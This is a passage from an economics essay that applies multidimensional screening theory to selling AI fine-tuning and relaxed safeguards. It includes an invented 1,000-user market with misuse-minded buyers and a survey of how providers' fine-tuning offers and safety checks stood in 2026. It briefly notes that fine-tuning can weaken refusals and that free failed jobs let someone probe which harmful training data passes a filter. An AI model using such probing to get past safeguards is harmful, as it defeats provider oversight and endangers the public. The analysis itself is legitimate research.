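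McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, instead treat the speed of each answer as part of the product. Their buyers differ in what they would pay, how many tasks they have and how much they mind waiting. The seller runs two kinds of hardware, and the faster kind costs more per hour. Serving people quickly also means processing fewer requests together, which raises the cost of each request. If impatient buyers gain more accuracy-adjusted value from the faster hardware than patient buyers do, the seller can set prices at which each group picks its own tier. The seller then faces an ordinary Mussa–Rosen problem within each tier.

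McDougall and Sankaralingam tested this condition using performance figures for two generations of Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200, and found that it held in 83% of 105 cases. Two tiers earned 26–66% more profit than the best single tier when hardware costs were large relative to the value of a request. When requests were very valuable, the faster chips were best for everyone, so one tier was enough.

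Those gains are much larger than the roughly 10% that studies of second-degree price discrimination have typically found. One reason is that they include the savings from putting patient customers on cheaper machines, which a seller would want even if it knew every customer's type. The calculation also uses measured hardware performance but assumes customers' preferences, so it estimates what a seller might gain if those preferences differed as assumed.

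Another difficulty is that the theorem's prices are set separately for each level of willingness to pay, which the seller cannot see. A patient bank with very valuable requests might pay more for a small gain in speed than an impatient student would pay for a large one. A single surcharge for speed could then attract the bank and put off the student.

The two approaches also differ on volume discounts. McDougall and Sankaralingam find that the price per task should not depend on how many tasks a customer has, because the cost of serving tasks soon grows in proportion to their number. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, heavier users pay less per token. Flat token prices fit McDougall and Sankaralingam's result, while negotiated discounts fit Bergemann and colleagues' model, so a provider that offers both does not clearly support either theory.

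### Why the best menu may be much longer

All of these results depend on reducing buyers' many differences to one dimension at a time. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing*, a November 2026 paper that incorporates results from theses of 2000 and 2006, analyzes pricing without that reduction. In its model, a seller offers a product with two continuously variable attributes, and buyers differ in how much they value each. For almost any population of buyers (in a precise mathematical sense), the most profitable menu contains infinitely many versions.

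The argument starts with a seller who offers a few versions and adds another with half the quality of an existing one at slightly less than half its price. The new version attracts some new buyers but reduces revenue from existing ones, and the two effects roughly cancel. With a single attribute, the seller can do nothing more, and in the simplest case it does best to sell one version. With two attributes, it can replace the half-quality version with a series, some stronger in one attribute and some in the other, to match buyers' tastes. This longer menu can divide buyers along curves instead of only along straight lines, so even a slight change in the population of buyers can make it more profitable than the short one.

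In this model, buyers who face a constant price for an attribute want either as much of it as possible or none, so each two-part tariff produces only a few distinct choices. For a typical population, no menu of two-part tariffs is optimal unless the seller limits use, and even then the seller would need infinitely many tariffs. The result also holds if costs are convex, as in Mussa and Rosen's model.

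This is consistent with the tariffs that Bergemann and colleagues derive. They also allow a different tariff for every θ, and their assumptions about tasks reduce buyers to a single dimension. The theorem suggests that this reduction is a special case, and that small departures from those assumptions would require a more elaborate menu.

AI companies offer a limited number of versions. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* explains short menus by the costs of complexity, since sellers have to design and market each version and buyers have to compare them. As these costs fall, the best menu gets longer. Amazon's cloud computing service, for instance, offered one type of rented computer in 2006 and 1,366 in a single region by 2026.

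An AI company with three or four tiers therefore probably sorts its customers much less finely than it could. Customers with quite different tastes will share a tier, so the tier someone bought is only a rough guide to what they wanted.

### Safeguards and harm

These models predict who customises or who pays for speed, but not who wants fewer refusals. None of them includes safeguards as an attribute of the product. They also leave harm out of the seller's costs, so in them a sale that helps someone commit a crime costs the seller no more than any other. Zhong states that the result on urgency does not cover "refusal behavior".

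As in Mussa and Rosen's model, a ransomware gang and a law firm with the same θ buy the same package, whatever the prices. A seller that controlled which tasks its tokens were used for could treat the two buyers differently by refusing to supply tokens for attacks. That control is the closest the paper comes to a usage restriction, but the seller in the paper uses it only to raise profit.

The pricing model can account for refusals by treating a refused task as worth nothing to the buyer. For example, a security tester who values every task at 0.8 has a θ of 0.8. If the provider's filters block half of those tasks, θ falls to about 0.57. That is below the cutoff of 2/3 in the worked example, so the tester no longer pays for fine-tuning. As long as fine-tuning leaves the filters in place, people who meet many refusals are less likely to customise, because they have fewer uses to spread the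 investment over.

The prediction could reverse if fine-tuning also weakened refusals. The tester and a law firm with the same θ would then value the same fine-tuning differently, because the tester would be paying partly to recover the blocked tasks, while the law firm, which has no blocked tasks, would be paying only for better work on contracts.

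## When buyers differ both in wanting customisation and in wanting fewer safeguards

If fine-tuning also weakens refusals, a customer who buys it gets a model that is better at the customer's own work and also refuses less. Some customers, like the law firm, want only one of these changes. Describing each buyer then takes two numbers instead of one, for how much they value customisation and how much they value fewer safeguards, and this changes the theory of menus a good deal.

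### Two tastes and two attributes

Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, extended Mussa and Rosen's model to products with several attributes and buyers with a separate taste for each. With two attributes, a buyer's type is a pair x = (x₁, x₂) and a product is a pair y = (y₁, y₂). Here y₁ can stand for the amount of customisation and y₂ for how far the seller relaxes the safeguards. A buyer who pays p gets a surplus of

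x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ − p

or x·y − p for short. So x₁ is what the buyer would pay for one more unit of customisation, and x₂ is the same for relaxed safeguards. As before, each buyer takes one product or none, and a buyer who takes none gets zero.

A seller who chose a product and price for each type would have to check that no type preferred a product meant for another. Rochet and Choné avoid this by working with buyers' surplus instead. The surplus of a buyer of type x who picks the best item on the menu is u(x). If x₁ rises slightly, the buyer's surplus rises by y₁ times as much, because the buyer values each of the y₁ units slightly more. The slope of u in the x₁ direction is therefore the amount of customisation the buyer chose, and the slope in the x₂ direction is the amount of relaxation. Together, these slopes make the product bought the gradient of u, written ∇u. The function is also convex,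 meaning that it never curves downwards, because it is the highest of a set of straight-line functions, one for each item on the menu.

This also works in reverse. For any convex u, some menu produces it, with each buyer paying x·∇u − u. The seller can therefore choose the function u instead of the menu. Its problem is to maximise the average over all buyers of

x·∇u(x) − C(∇u(x)) − u(x)

where C is the cost of supplying the product, u is convex and u is never negative. Convexity replaces all the self-selection constraints, and the ban on negative values is the participation constraint.

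Convexity becomes the main difficulty when there are two attributes. With one, it just means that quality rises with type, and the seller's best menu usually has that property anyway. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, a survey by Rochet (2024), explains the difference. Buyers with one taste can be ranked, and each is tempted by the version meant for the next buyer down. Buyers with two tastes have no natural order, so which version tempts which buyer depends on the very menu the seller is trying to find.

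Where the seller gives every type a different product, it still weighs extra revenue from the buyers near x against lower prices for others. If types are spread evenly and the cost is (y₁² + y₂²)/2, the best menu satisfies

∂y₁/∂x₁ + ∂y₂/∂x₂ = 3

In the one-attribute version of this market, the best quality was 2θ − 1, which rises by 2 for each unit of θ. That rate and the quality at the top were enough to work out every buyer's version. The new condition fixes only the sum of two rates, so the seller can't calculate each buyer's virtual value separately and has to solve for the whole market at once. This usually takes a computer. *A General Solution to the Quasi Linear Screening Problem* (Carlier, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) provides an algorithm.

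The economist Robert Wilson found an exact solution to one case in 1993, which Aryal and Zincenko (2026) set out in *Identification and Estimation of Multidimensional Screening*. Neither taste is negative, and types are spread evenly over the quarter-disc where x₁² + x₂² is at most 1. The seller excludes everyone for whom that sum is 1/3 or less, who make up a third of the market, and gives everyone else

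y = ½ (3 − 1/(x₁² + x₂²)) x

The efficient product for a buyer at (0.6, 0.6) has 0.6 of each attribute, but this seller supplies about 0.48 of each. A buyer at (0.8, 0.6), on the outer edge, gets the efficient amount of both. Every buyer gets the attributes in proportion to their tastes, so someone who saw only the purchases could work out both tastes for each buyer.

Rochet and Choné proved that this result fails after an arbitrarily small shift in everyone's tastes, because the seller would then do best to sell the same product to some buyers whose tastes differ.

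### Who stays on the standard model

Armstrong (1996), in *Multiproduct Nonlinear Pricing*, showed that a seller with several attributes will nearly always exclude some low-value consumers from all its products. With a single attribute, whether the seller excludes anyone depends on how tastes are distributed.

Suppose the seller's menu gives zero surplus only to the type with the lowest taste for both attributes. If the seller raises every price by a small amount ε, it gains ε from almost every customer and loses only those whose surplus was below ε. The lost customers have nearly the lowest taste for both attributes, so they lie in a small triangle in the corner of the market, with sides proportional to ε and an area proportional to ε². Halving the price rise halves the gain but quarters the loss, so a small enough rise always increases profit. With one attribute, the lost customers would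 lie in a strip of length proportional to ε, so the gain and the loss would shrink in proportion, and the seller might do better to keep everyone.

Figalli, Kim and McCann (2009), in *When Is Multidimensional Screening a Convex Program?*, extended Armstrong's result to a much wider class of preferences. They also cite work by Deneckere and Severinov on markets where buyers have two tastes but products vary in only one attribute. Exclusion is less common in those markets.

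The size of the excluded group depends on how much the least interested buyers would pay. O'Brien (2026), in *Monopolist Nonlinear Pricing in a Seller's Market*, adds the same amount to every buyer's tastes and proves that the excluded share falls towards zero as that amount grows. For tastes spread evenly between a and a + 1 for each attribute, with a above about 2.1, the excluded buyers fill a triangle in the lowest corner with two sides of length

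(√(4a² + 6) − 2a)/3

The triangle contains 1.3% of buyers if tastes range from 3 to 4, and about 0.12% if they range from 10 to 11.

Many people who use AI models would probably pay almost nothing for customisation or relaxed safeguards. A provider that prices these features for profit should therefore expect to exclude a large group, who would stay on the standard model. Those excluded would be the people willing to pay little for the features, whatever they want them for.

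### Buyers who share a product

Rochet and Choné's more surprising result is that the seller offers the same product to some buyers with different tastes. Consider three buyers with tastes (4, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3). The third buyer's tastes are the average of the other two's, and so is that buyer's surplus from any product at any price. The seller therefore cannot offer the third buyer a good deal without offering at least as good a deal to one of the others. Near the bottom of the market, the seller would like to serve buyers in the middle while leaving those on either side with no surplus. Because it can't, it does best by selling all of them the same product.

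Rochet and Choné solved this problem for buyers spread evenly over a square. In their solution, buyers with low tastes for both attributes buy nothing, and buyers with high tastes each get their own product. Buyers in between who have the same total taste, x₁ + x₂, all buy the same product, which has equal amounts of both attributes. Figalli and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a car manufacturer that doesn't sell to the low end of the market, offers mid-range customers a single line of compromise models, and tailors expensive cars to individual tastes.

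A mid-range purchase therefore shows the total strength of a buyer's tastes for customisation and fewer safeguards, but not how strong each taste is. This can be true even when the menu has infinitely many versions, because the versions meant for these buyers all lie along one line.

Rochet and Choné's 1998 solution for the square wrongly assumed that the products on offer formed a straight line of basic versions attached to a square of tailored ones. According to Rochet, a computer calculation that Ekeland and Moreno published in 2010 showed a shape more like a stingray, with a smooth curve where the line meets the square. McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on "Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening"*, then proved that the original solution was inconsistent and indicated how to repair it.

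The repaired solution has two kinds of bunching, which McCann and Zhang describe in *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023). Buyers who share a product all get the same surplus from it in blunt bunching, as in Rochet and Choné's solution, but different amounts in targeted bunching. McCann, Rankin and Zhang found in *The Monopolist's Free Boundary Problem in the Plane* (2024) that as buyers' tastes rise, targeted bunching appears first and blunt bunching later.

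The correction changes which mid-range buyers share a product (bunching), but buyers at the top still get more variety than those below them. It is less certain how common bunching is outside worked examples. Rochet and Choné give a condition under which it must occur and argue that it usually will, but Rochet's 2024 survey still describes its generality as a conjecture.

### What a customer's tier reveals

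Aryal and Zincenko studied how much an outsider could learn from purchases in a market like this. A customer with a tailored product buys more of each attribute until a little more would cost what it is worth to them. Anyone who knows the full price schedule can therefore work out both tastes from the purchase. Aryal and Zincenko illustrated the method with simulated data based on Chinese mobile phone plans, where customers choose how much calling and data to buy. The method doesn't work for customers who share a product with others, so to cover them, they have to assume that tastes across the market follow a particular mathematical form.

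A phone plan can vary two features separately, but a single ladder of AI tiers changes customisation and safeguards together. Suppose that each step up the ladder adds one unit of customisation and one unit of relaxed safeguards, which a buyer values at x₁ and x₂ respectively. Tier h is then worth h(x₁ + x₂) to that buyer, so buyers with the same total choose the same tier, whatever the prices and however many tiers there are. A law firm at (80, 0), a tester at (0, 80) and a bank at (40, 40) therefore all end up on the same tier. Rochet and Choné's seller could separate its mid-range buyers but finds it unprofitable, whereas a seller with one ladder cannot separate buyers who have the same total.

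A ladder can also add the features at different steps, with customisation on the middle tier and relaxed safeguards only at the top. This reveals more about buyers, because the law firm stops at the middle tier. But someone who wants only relaxed safeguards has to buy customisation as well, and shares the top tier with people who want both. A buyer choosing between two tiers compares the extra price with the combined value of everything the higher tier adds, so the choice shows only whether that value exceeds the extra price.

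### An invented market of 1,000 users

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the design of the menu can matter. A provider has 1,000 users and can sell two features, customisation and fewer safeguards. The table gives the value each feature would add for each user, beyond the standard model and anything available free elsewhere.

| Group | Users | Value of customisation | Value of fewer safeguards |
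|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Professionals with a legitimate need | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Misuse-minded users with little money | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| Misuse-minded users with ample money | 2 | 10 | 200 |
| Casual users | 808 | 5 | 0 |

Each user values the two features together at the sum of their separate values. The features cost nothing to supply, and users buy when they are indifferent. Of the 92 users in this market who want fewer safeguards, 62 are misuse-minded. That proportion is an assumption chosen to make the effects easy to see, not an estimate.

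Menu A sells the two features only as a package, for 80. This resembles a fine-tuning tier in which training also weakens refusals. The firms, the professionals and the two well-funded misuse-minded users buy it, for a total of 132 buyers and revenue of 10,560. Through self-selection, people who want fewer safeguards make up 24% of buyers, compared with 9% of all users, although only 32 of these 92 people buy the package. Misuse-minded users make up 1.5% of buyers, compared with 6.2% of all users, because most of them can't afford it.

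Menu B offers the features separately, customisation for 80 and fewer safeguards for 25. Only the firms buy customisation, so nobody in the customisable tier wants fewer safeguards. All 92 people who do want fewer safeguards buy that feature alone, and 62 of them are misuse-minded. Revenue is 10,300.

Menu C offers customisation alone for 80 and both features for 90, but not fewer safeguards alone. The firms buy customisation alone. The professionals and the two well-funded misuse-minded users buy both features, so 2 of the 32 buyers of both are misuse-minded. Revenue is 10,880, the highest of the three menus.

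| Menu | Revenue | Users who get fewer safeguards | Misuse-minded users among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: both features for 80 | 10,560 | 132 | 2 |
| B: customisation for 80, fewer safeguards for 25 | 10,300 | 92 | 62 |
| C: customisation for 80, both for 90 | 10,880 | 32 | 2 |

Menu C earns 320 more than menu A because it charges the 32 buyers who want fewer safeguards an extra 10 each without losing the firms. It also avoids giving 100 firms a less restricted model they have no use for. Some firms would rather keep the safeguards, as a school might. If each firm would pay 5 to avoid losing them, the price of menu A's package would have to fall to 75, which would reduce the menu's revenue to 9,900. Menus B and C would earn as much as before.

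The seller earns 580 more from menu C than from menu B. It gives up 1,500 from the 60 misuse-minded users with little money but collects 65 more from each of the other 32 users who want fewer safeguards. The most profitable menu here also keeps out most of the misuse-minded users, but only because they are poor. The seller can't charge professionals the higher price while also offering fewer safeguards at a price the 60 can afford.

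The two misuse-minded users who still buy under menu C each pay 90 for features they value at 210, and keep the other 120 as an information rent. In this example, a well-funded criminal pays a price set by what honest professionals can afford. A high price reduces the number of misuse-minded buyers from 62 to 2, but the two who remain are those with the most money. Revenue figures don't measure whether those two could do more damage than the other 60.

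### Small changes in price and large changes in who buys

Menu B's result is very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the seller charged 70 for fewer safeguards instead of 25, revenue would fall by 60, to 10,240, but the number of misuse-minded buyers would fall from 62 to 2. A provider would choose the higher price if avoiding each of those 60 customers were worth more than 1 to it. It would also choose that price on revenue alone if the 60 valued fewer safeguards at 24 instead of 25.

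A more elaborate menu can have the opposite effect. Rochet notes that sellers of several goods sometimes earn more by including offers that deliver a good only with some probability. For example, Gregory Pavlov studied a seller with two goods that cost nothing to produce, where buyers' values for each good are spread evenly between c and c + 1. He showed in 2011 that the most profitable menu includes such offers whenever c is between 0 and 0.77. A model with partly relaxed safeguards can play the same role as a chance of getting one with fully relaxed safeguards.

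Suppose the seller adds to menu C a version that gives each user two-ninths of the value of fewer safeguards. It charges 5.55 for this version, just under what it is worth to the 60 misuse-minded users with little money. To stop the professionals from switching to it, the seller also has to cut the price of both features together from 90 to just under 80, and it takes a little more off the price of customisation alone so that the firms don't switch. Revenue rises only slightly, to about 10,890, and the 60 misuse-minded users are the new version's only customers. So none of menus A, B and C is the most profitable possible, and adjusting a menu to raise revenue can bring back users whom a simpler menu had kept out.

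All of this assumes that the seller knows how demand for the two features is correlated. A provider might know the demand for each feature but not which customers want both. Carroll (2017) proves in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening* that a seller in this position maximises its worst-case profit by screening for each feature separately.

Suppose that in the example 30 of the firms valued fewer safeguards at 70, and the 30 professionals valued them at nothing. Demand for each feature on its own would be the same as before, so menu B would still earn 10,300. But menu A would earn only 8,160, and menu C 8,480, unless the seller noticed the change and adjusted its prices. A cautious seller therefore has a commercial reason to prefer menu B, which in the original market sells the option of fewer safeguards mainly to misuse-minded users.

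### If misuse-minded users could pay more

Menus A and C keep most misuse-minded users out only because those users would pay so little. Armstrong's *Price Discrimination by a Many-Product Firm* (1999) suggests that one reason tastes for different products may be correlated is that richer customers can pay more for everything. When tastes are independent and a firm sells many products, each customer's high and low tastes roughly cancel out, and a single fee plus cost-based prices can capture almost all the surplus. With only two features, little cancels out, so the result depends on who has money and what they want.

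Suppose the 60 poorer misuse-minded users come to value fewer safeguards at 40 instead of 25, perhaps because fraud has become more lucrative. Menu C at its old prices still keeps them out and earns 10,880, but menu B, with fewer safeguards priced at 40, earns 11,680. A seller interested only in revenue would switch to menu B and sell to all 62 misuse-minded users. The switch raises revenue once the 60 value fewer safeguards at a little over 31, which is less than half of what the professionals would pay.

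If the value these 60 buyers place on fewer safeguards rises to 95, they buy both features for 90 at menu C's original prices, although they have no use for the customisation. Of the 92 buyers of both features, 62 are then misuse-minded, compared with 2 of 32 before. Revenue is 16,280, more than menu A or menu B could earn at any prices, so the seller would see no reason in its sales figures to object.

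The seller also could not identify misuse-minded users by what they chose, since professionals bought the same version at the same price. Whether people who want fewer safeguards end up in a customisable tier therefore depends mostly on how the seller bundles customisation with reduced safeguards. How many of those people intend harm depends on whether misuse-minded users can pay as much as the professionals who also want fewer safeguards.

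## How fine-tuning access is actually sold

By December 2026, several leading AI companies had stopped selling fine-tuning to anyone willing to pay a posted price. OpenAI had closed it to new customers and was about to end it for the rest, Mistral no longer supported it, and Amazon was vetting applicants for its most extensive version. Customers who just wanted to pay and start training could still use Google, Microsoft or Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

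### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning lets a developer upload a file of examples, start a training job and then use the tuned model through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI is withdrawing the service in three steps. On 7 May 2026, it stopped taking jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it began turning away organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days as well. On 6 January 2027, it will stop taking new jobs from anyone.

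Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with all the models customers had fine-tuned from them. Someone who starts a job on the last permitted day will have the tuned model for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four, but does not offer fine-tuning for it.

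Neither OpenAI's timeline nor its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, gives a reason for the withdrawal or mentions safety. The guide just announces that the company is winding the platform down. The parts of OpenAI's email that one customer quoted in a forum thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, don't explain it either. The customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, and someone in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that it was short of chips.

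OpenAI never opened its newer generations to public fine-tuning. The guide refers to tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and customers could later tune GPT-4o, as well as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (a small reasoning model), both released in April 2025. GPT-5 followed that August, but only selected customers could tune it, for instance through Microsoft. OpenAI's November 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, includes several models from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, but its fine-tuning section lists only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

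### What the other providers offer

Microsoft sells fine-tuning through Foundry, part of its Azure cloud service. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and o4-mini as generally available. It also listed four models with public weights, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. That month, Microsoft moved GPT-5 from private preview to "gated" general availability, which still limits who can use it.

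Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a procedure that is also self-service. A customer picks a Gemini model, uploads a few hundred examples and gets a tuned version that runs on Google's servers. Google has been slow to include its newer models. In the April 2026 Google forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer asked how to replace a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google planned to shut down in June. No Gemini 3 model was open to tuning at the time of the post. By mid-June, Google had added Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to the news aggregator StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The headline suggests that Gemini 3.5 Pro was included, but the only Pro model on the list was still Gemini 2.5 Pro.

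Amazon offers two levels of customisation for its Nova models. Customers of its cloud business, AWS, can use the standard tools without a subscription. Subscribers to Nova Forge, which AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) introduced, can also start from a partly trained Nova model, mix their own data with Amazon's from pre-training onwards, and get new Nova models before their wide release. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, the Nova team must approve each subscription. AWS shows the annual fee only to customers who log in, but SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) reported that AWS told CNBC the fee was $100,000.

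Mistral AI's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* still explains how to tune eight models, including the company's Large model, but it carries a notice that the company no longer actively supports the feature. Thinking Machines Lab keeps adding models to Tinker. Its *Models & Pricing* listed more than 20 in November 2026, ranging from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion.

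| Provider | Models open to tuning | Price | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | $25 or $5 per million training tokens | Existing customers with recent use, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry (May 2026) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, four open models; GPT-5 | Three rates for training, plus an hourly fee for hosting | Azure customers; selected customers only for GPT-5 |
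| Google Vertex AI (June 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 family | Per training token | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nova | Using a tuned model on demand costs the same as using the original | AWS customers |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova, including early and unreleased versions | Reportedly $100,000 a year | Subscribers whom Amazon approves |
| Mistral | Eight models, including Large | At least $4 per job, plus $2 a month for storage | Self-service, but no longer supported |
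| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | More than 20 open models | $0.40 (gpt-oss-20b) to $32 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) per million training tokens | Anyone who signs up |

### Whether the prices sort customers

Most of these prices would exclude hardly anyone. OpenAI advises customers to start with 50 examples. If each is 500 tokens long and the model goes through them three times, training costs $1.88 for GPT-4.1 and $2.40 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The law firm from earlier sections, using 3,000 contracts of 5,000 tokens each, also three times, would pay $1,125 to train GPT-4.1, $1,440 for Kimi K3.1 Pro or $18 for gpt-oss-20b. Preparing the examples would probably cost the firm more than training any of these models. The need for good data therefore screens customers even where the price does not, and Microsoft warns that poor examples can make a model worse.

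Thinking Machines Lab appears to base Tinker's prices on its own costs. It charges by how many parameters a model uses for each token, which largely determines how much computing the training takes. Its Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters cost $0.74, $1.46 and $4.10 per million training tokens, or 15 to 18 cents per billion parameters. A seller that based its prices on how much customers were willing to pay would have no particular reason to keep that ratio so steady.

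Nova Forge's $100,000 fee would cover training GPT-4.1 on 4 billion tokens, enough to repeat the law firm's job almost 90 times. Only an organisation that expects to gain a great deal from customisation would pay it, so this offer comes closest to the theory's prediction that only the highest-value buyers fine-tune. Part of the fee may reflect Amazon's costs, since subscribers get data and early models that other customers don't.

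Microsoft also charges a fixed hourly fee for hosting a tuned model, whether or not the customer uses it. If nobody uses the model for 15 days, Microsoft deletes the deployment, though the customer keeps the model and can deploy it again. The fee resembles the upfront part of a two-part tariff. It puts off a customer who would send a few requests a day but matters little to one who would send thousands. But the fee might only cover a cost, because a model tuned for one customer can occupy computing capacity even when idle.

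Providers differ on whether to charge more for using a tuned model. OpenAI charges $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens for *GPT-4.1 mini*, and exactly twice as much for a tuned version. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* has the same on-demand price for tuned and untuned Nova models. The AWS policy fits the pricing model of Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, in which customers pay no special premium for customisation. They noticed OpenAI's surcharge in its January 2025 prices but could not explain it, and it has lasted almost two years.

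Some of these offers contain menus in the textbook sense, but the menus sort customers by other preferences. Microsoft offers three kinds of training. The standard kind keeps the data in one region, and a cheaper "Global" kind may move them elsewhere. Microsoft priced the "Developer" kind at half the Global rate, but it runs on idle machines and may be interrupted. Customers reveal by their choice how much they care about where their data are kept and how long they wait.

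In July 2026, OpenAI charged customers half as much to use a tuned o4-mini if they shared data with the company. This discount sorts customers by how much they value privacy. A fraudster and a hospital with patient records both have reason to pay the full price, so OpenAI could not use the choice to tell them apart.

### Sorting by past use and by approval

OpenAI's rules of May and July 2026 do not base access on price. After 7 May, newcomers could not buy fine-tuning at any price. In screening theory, the seller excludes only the customers who would pay the least, but OpenAI's first cut-off excluded all newcomers, including those who would have paid the most.

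The second cut-off tracks value only weakly. An organisation that has not used its tuned model for two months probably doesn't need it much, but as OpenAI words the rule, one request to an old tuned model would have counted as recent use. OpenAI had announced the wind-down eight weeks before the July deadline, so anyone who wanted to stay eligible had time to send that request, for less than a cent.

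The seller can observe past use, so these rules belong with third-degree price discrimination, like the museum's student card. They don't distinguish between purposes, so a fraudster who had already tuned a model could continue, while a hospital that first considered fine-tuning in June could not start.

For the most advanced customisation, providers choose their customers individually. Microsoft limits who can tune GPT-5, and Amazon approves each Nova Forge subscriber. Amazon's customers must both pay and be approved, so it is hard to tell how much the price affects who gets access. A ransomware gang with $100,000 to spend would still need approval from Amazon's Nova team. Google and Tinker leave the decision to the customer. According to *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*, a copy of Google's documentation, every Google project can run at least one tuning job at a time and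 has to ask only if it wants to run several at once.

### Older models and the top of the ladder

OpenAI customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 but can use GPT-6.2 Astra only untuned. The customers who value quality most will therefore not necessarily fine-tune, as they would if the tiers formed a single ladder with customisation at the top. Tuned GPT-4.1 also costs more than GPT-6.2 Sol, a much newer model. It is priced at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for Sol.

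The worked example of Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin illustrates how much this could matter. When tokens sell at cost, a quarter of buyers fine-tune a model whose base quality is 1. Suppose the seller adds a newer model that has a base quality of 4 and costs the same per token, but that nobody can tune. A buyer of type θ would get a surplus of 2θ² from the newer model, while buyers who would have tuned the old one would get 2θ⁴ + 1/8 from doing so. Only buyers with θ above about 0.97, about 0.1% of the market, would still tune the old model. If the newer model's base quality were above about 4.5, nobody would.

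The example assumes that fine-tuning and a better base model improve every task in the same way. On a narrow task, fine-tuning can make up for a large gap in general ability. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes how the investment firm Bridgewater trained an open Qwen model to pick out relevant financial news and similar information. The tuned model was right 84.66% of the time, against 78.2% for GPT-5.5, and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Thinking Machines Lab chose its best cases for this page, so they don't show how well fine-tuning usually works.

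Saving money seems to be a common motive for customising a model. Microsoft advertises shorter prompts and faster answers from smaller models, and Mistral AI's *Fine-tuning* explains that a tuned model typically works better than a larger one, partly because it doesn't need a long prompt. Customers who follow this advice fine-tune to send fewer input tokens. In Bergemann and colleagues' economic model, by contrast, fine-tuning makes input tokens more useful, so customers who fine-tune buy more of them. Customers who fine-tune to save money are likely to be organisations with a lot of repetitive work and a large bill, which may not be the ones that would pay most for the best available model.

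None of the 15 cases on Tinker's page is about making a model refuse less, but a company would be unlikely to advertise such a case.

Nova Forge comes much closer to being a top tier, because it combines the deepest customisation with early access to new models. Google is in between, since customers can tune a fairly recent Flash model but not a recent Pro one. On Tinker, customisation is not really a tier, because nearly everything on the list is offered for training.

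### Checks on the data and the tuned model

Providers that host a tuned model can check the data before training and the model afterwards to stop fine-tuning from weakening its safeguards. Microsoft does both. If Microsoft finds harmful content above a set severity in the training data, the job fails and it tells the customer which categories it found, such as violence or self-harm. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

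The test after training matters more for customers like the law firm. Its contracts contain nothing harmful, so they would pass any inspection, but training on them could still weaken the model's refusals. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails because of its data. This is fair to customers whose data is wrongly flagged, but it also lets someone find out for free which harmful examples get through.

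OpenAI also checks both the training data and the tuned model. Customers have complained that it blocked training files as unsafe, including a set of maths problems, and that a tuned model failed its safety tests although an earlier one trained on the same data had passed. One of the tests has "refusals" in its name, which suggests that OpenAI checks whether tuning has made the model refuse less, the side effect that would attract people who want fewer safeguards.

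Amazon gives Nova Forge subscribers more influence over safeguards. According to AWS, its Responsible AI Toolkit helps customers align a model with Amazon's guidelines during training and moderate its answers in use. The launch announcement calls these "custom safety guardrails", so customers have some freedom in setting them. Subscribers who start from a pre-training version also get a model that predates the stage at which developers usually teach refusals. Of the offers here, Nova Forge therefore most resembles customisation and influence over safeguards sold together at a high price.

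| Provider | Safety check on training data | Safety check on tuned model | Can the customer take the weights? | Can the provider filter use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No, customers reach the model through OpenAI | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | Yes, before deployment | No, only copy them between Azure accounts | Yes |
| Google Vertex AI | None in its published steps | Optional test of quality | No, the model runs on Google's servers | Yes |
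| Amazon Nova Forge | Tools for the customer | Tools for the customer | No export method described | Yes, with controls the customer can set |
| Mistral | None in its guide | None in its guide | No, customers reach the model through Mistral | Yes |
| Tinker | Customer is responsible | Customer is responsible | Yes | Only while the model runs on Tinker |

Google and Mistral don't list a safety check in their instructions, but they may still run one. The entry on Nova Forge's weights comes from Info-Tech Research Group, which noted that AWS documentation describes no way to export them.

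Tinker's customers have much more freedom. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), they are responsible for their own training data, and the company may monitor what they do but doesn't have to. They can also download the tuned weights and run the model elsewhere. The January 2026 terms excluded the company's own models from this unless it agreed in writing, but by November its product page offered downloads of any version a customer had saved. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also covers modified copies of its own models, but the company can't filter or monitor what a copy does once it is on someone else's computer.

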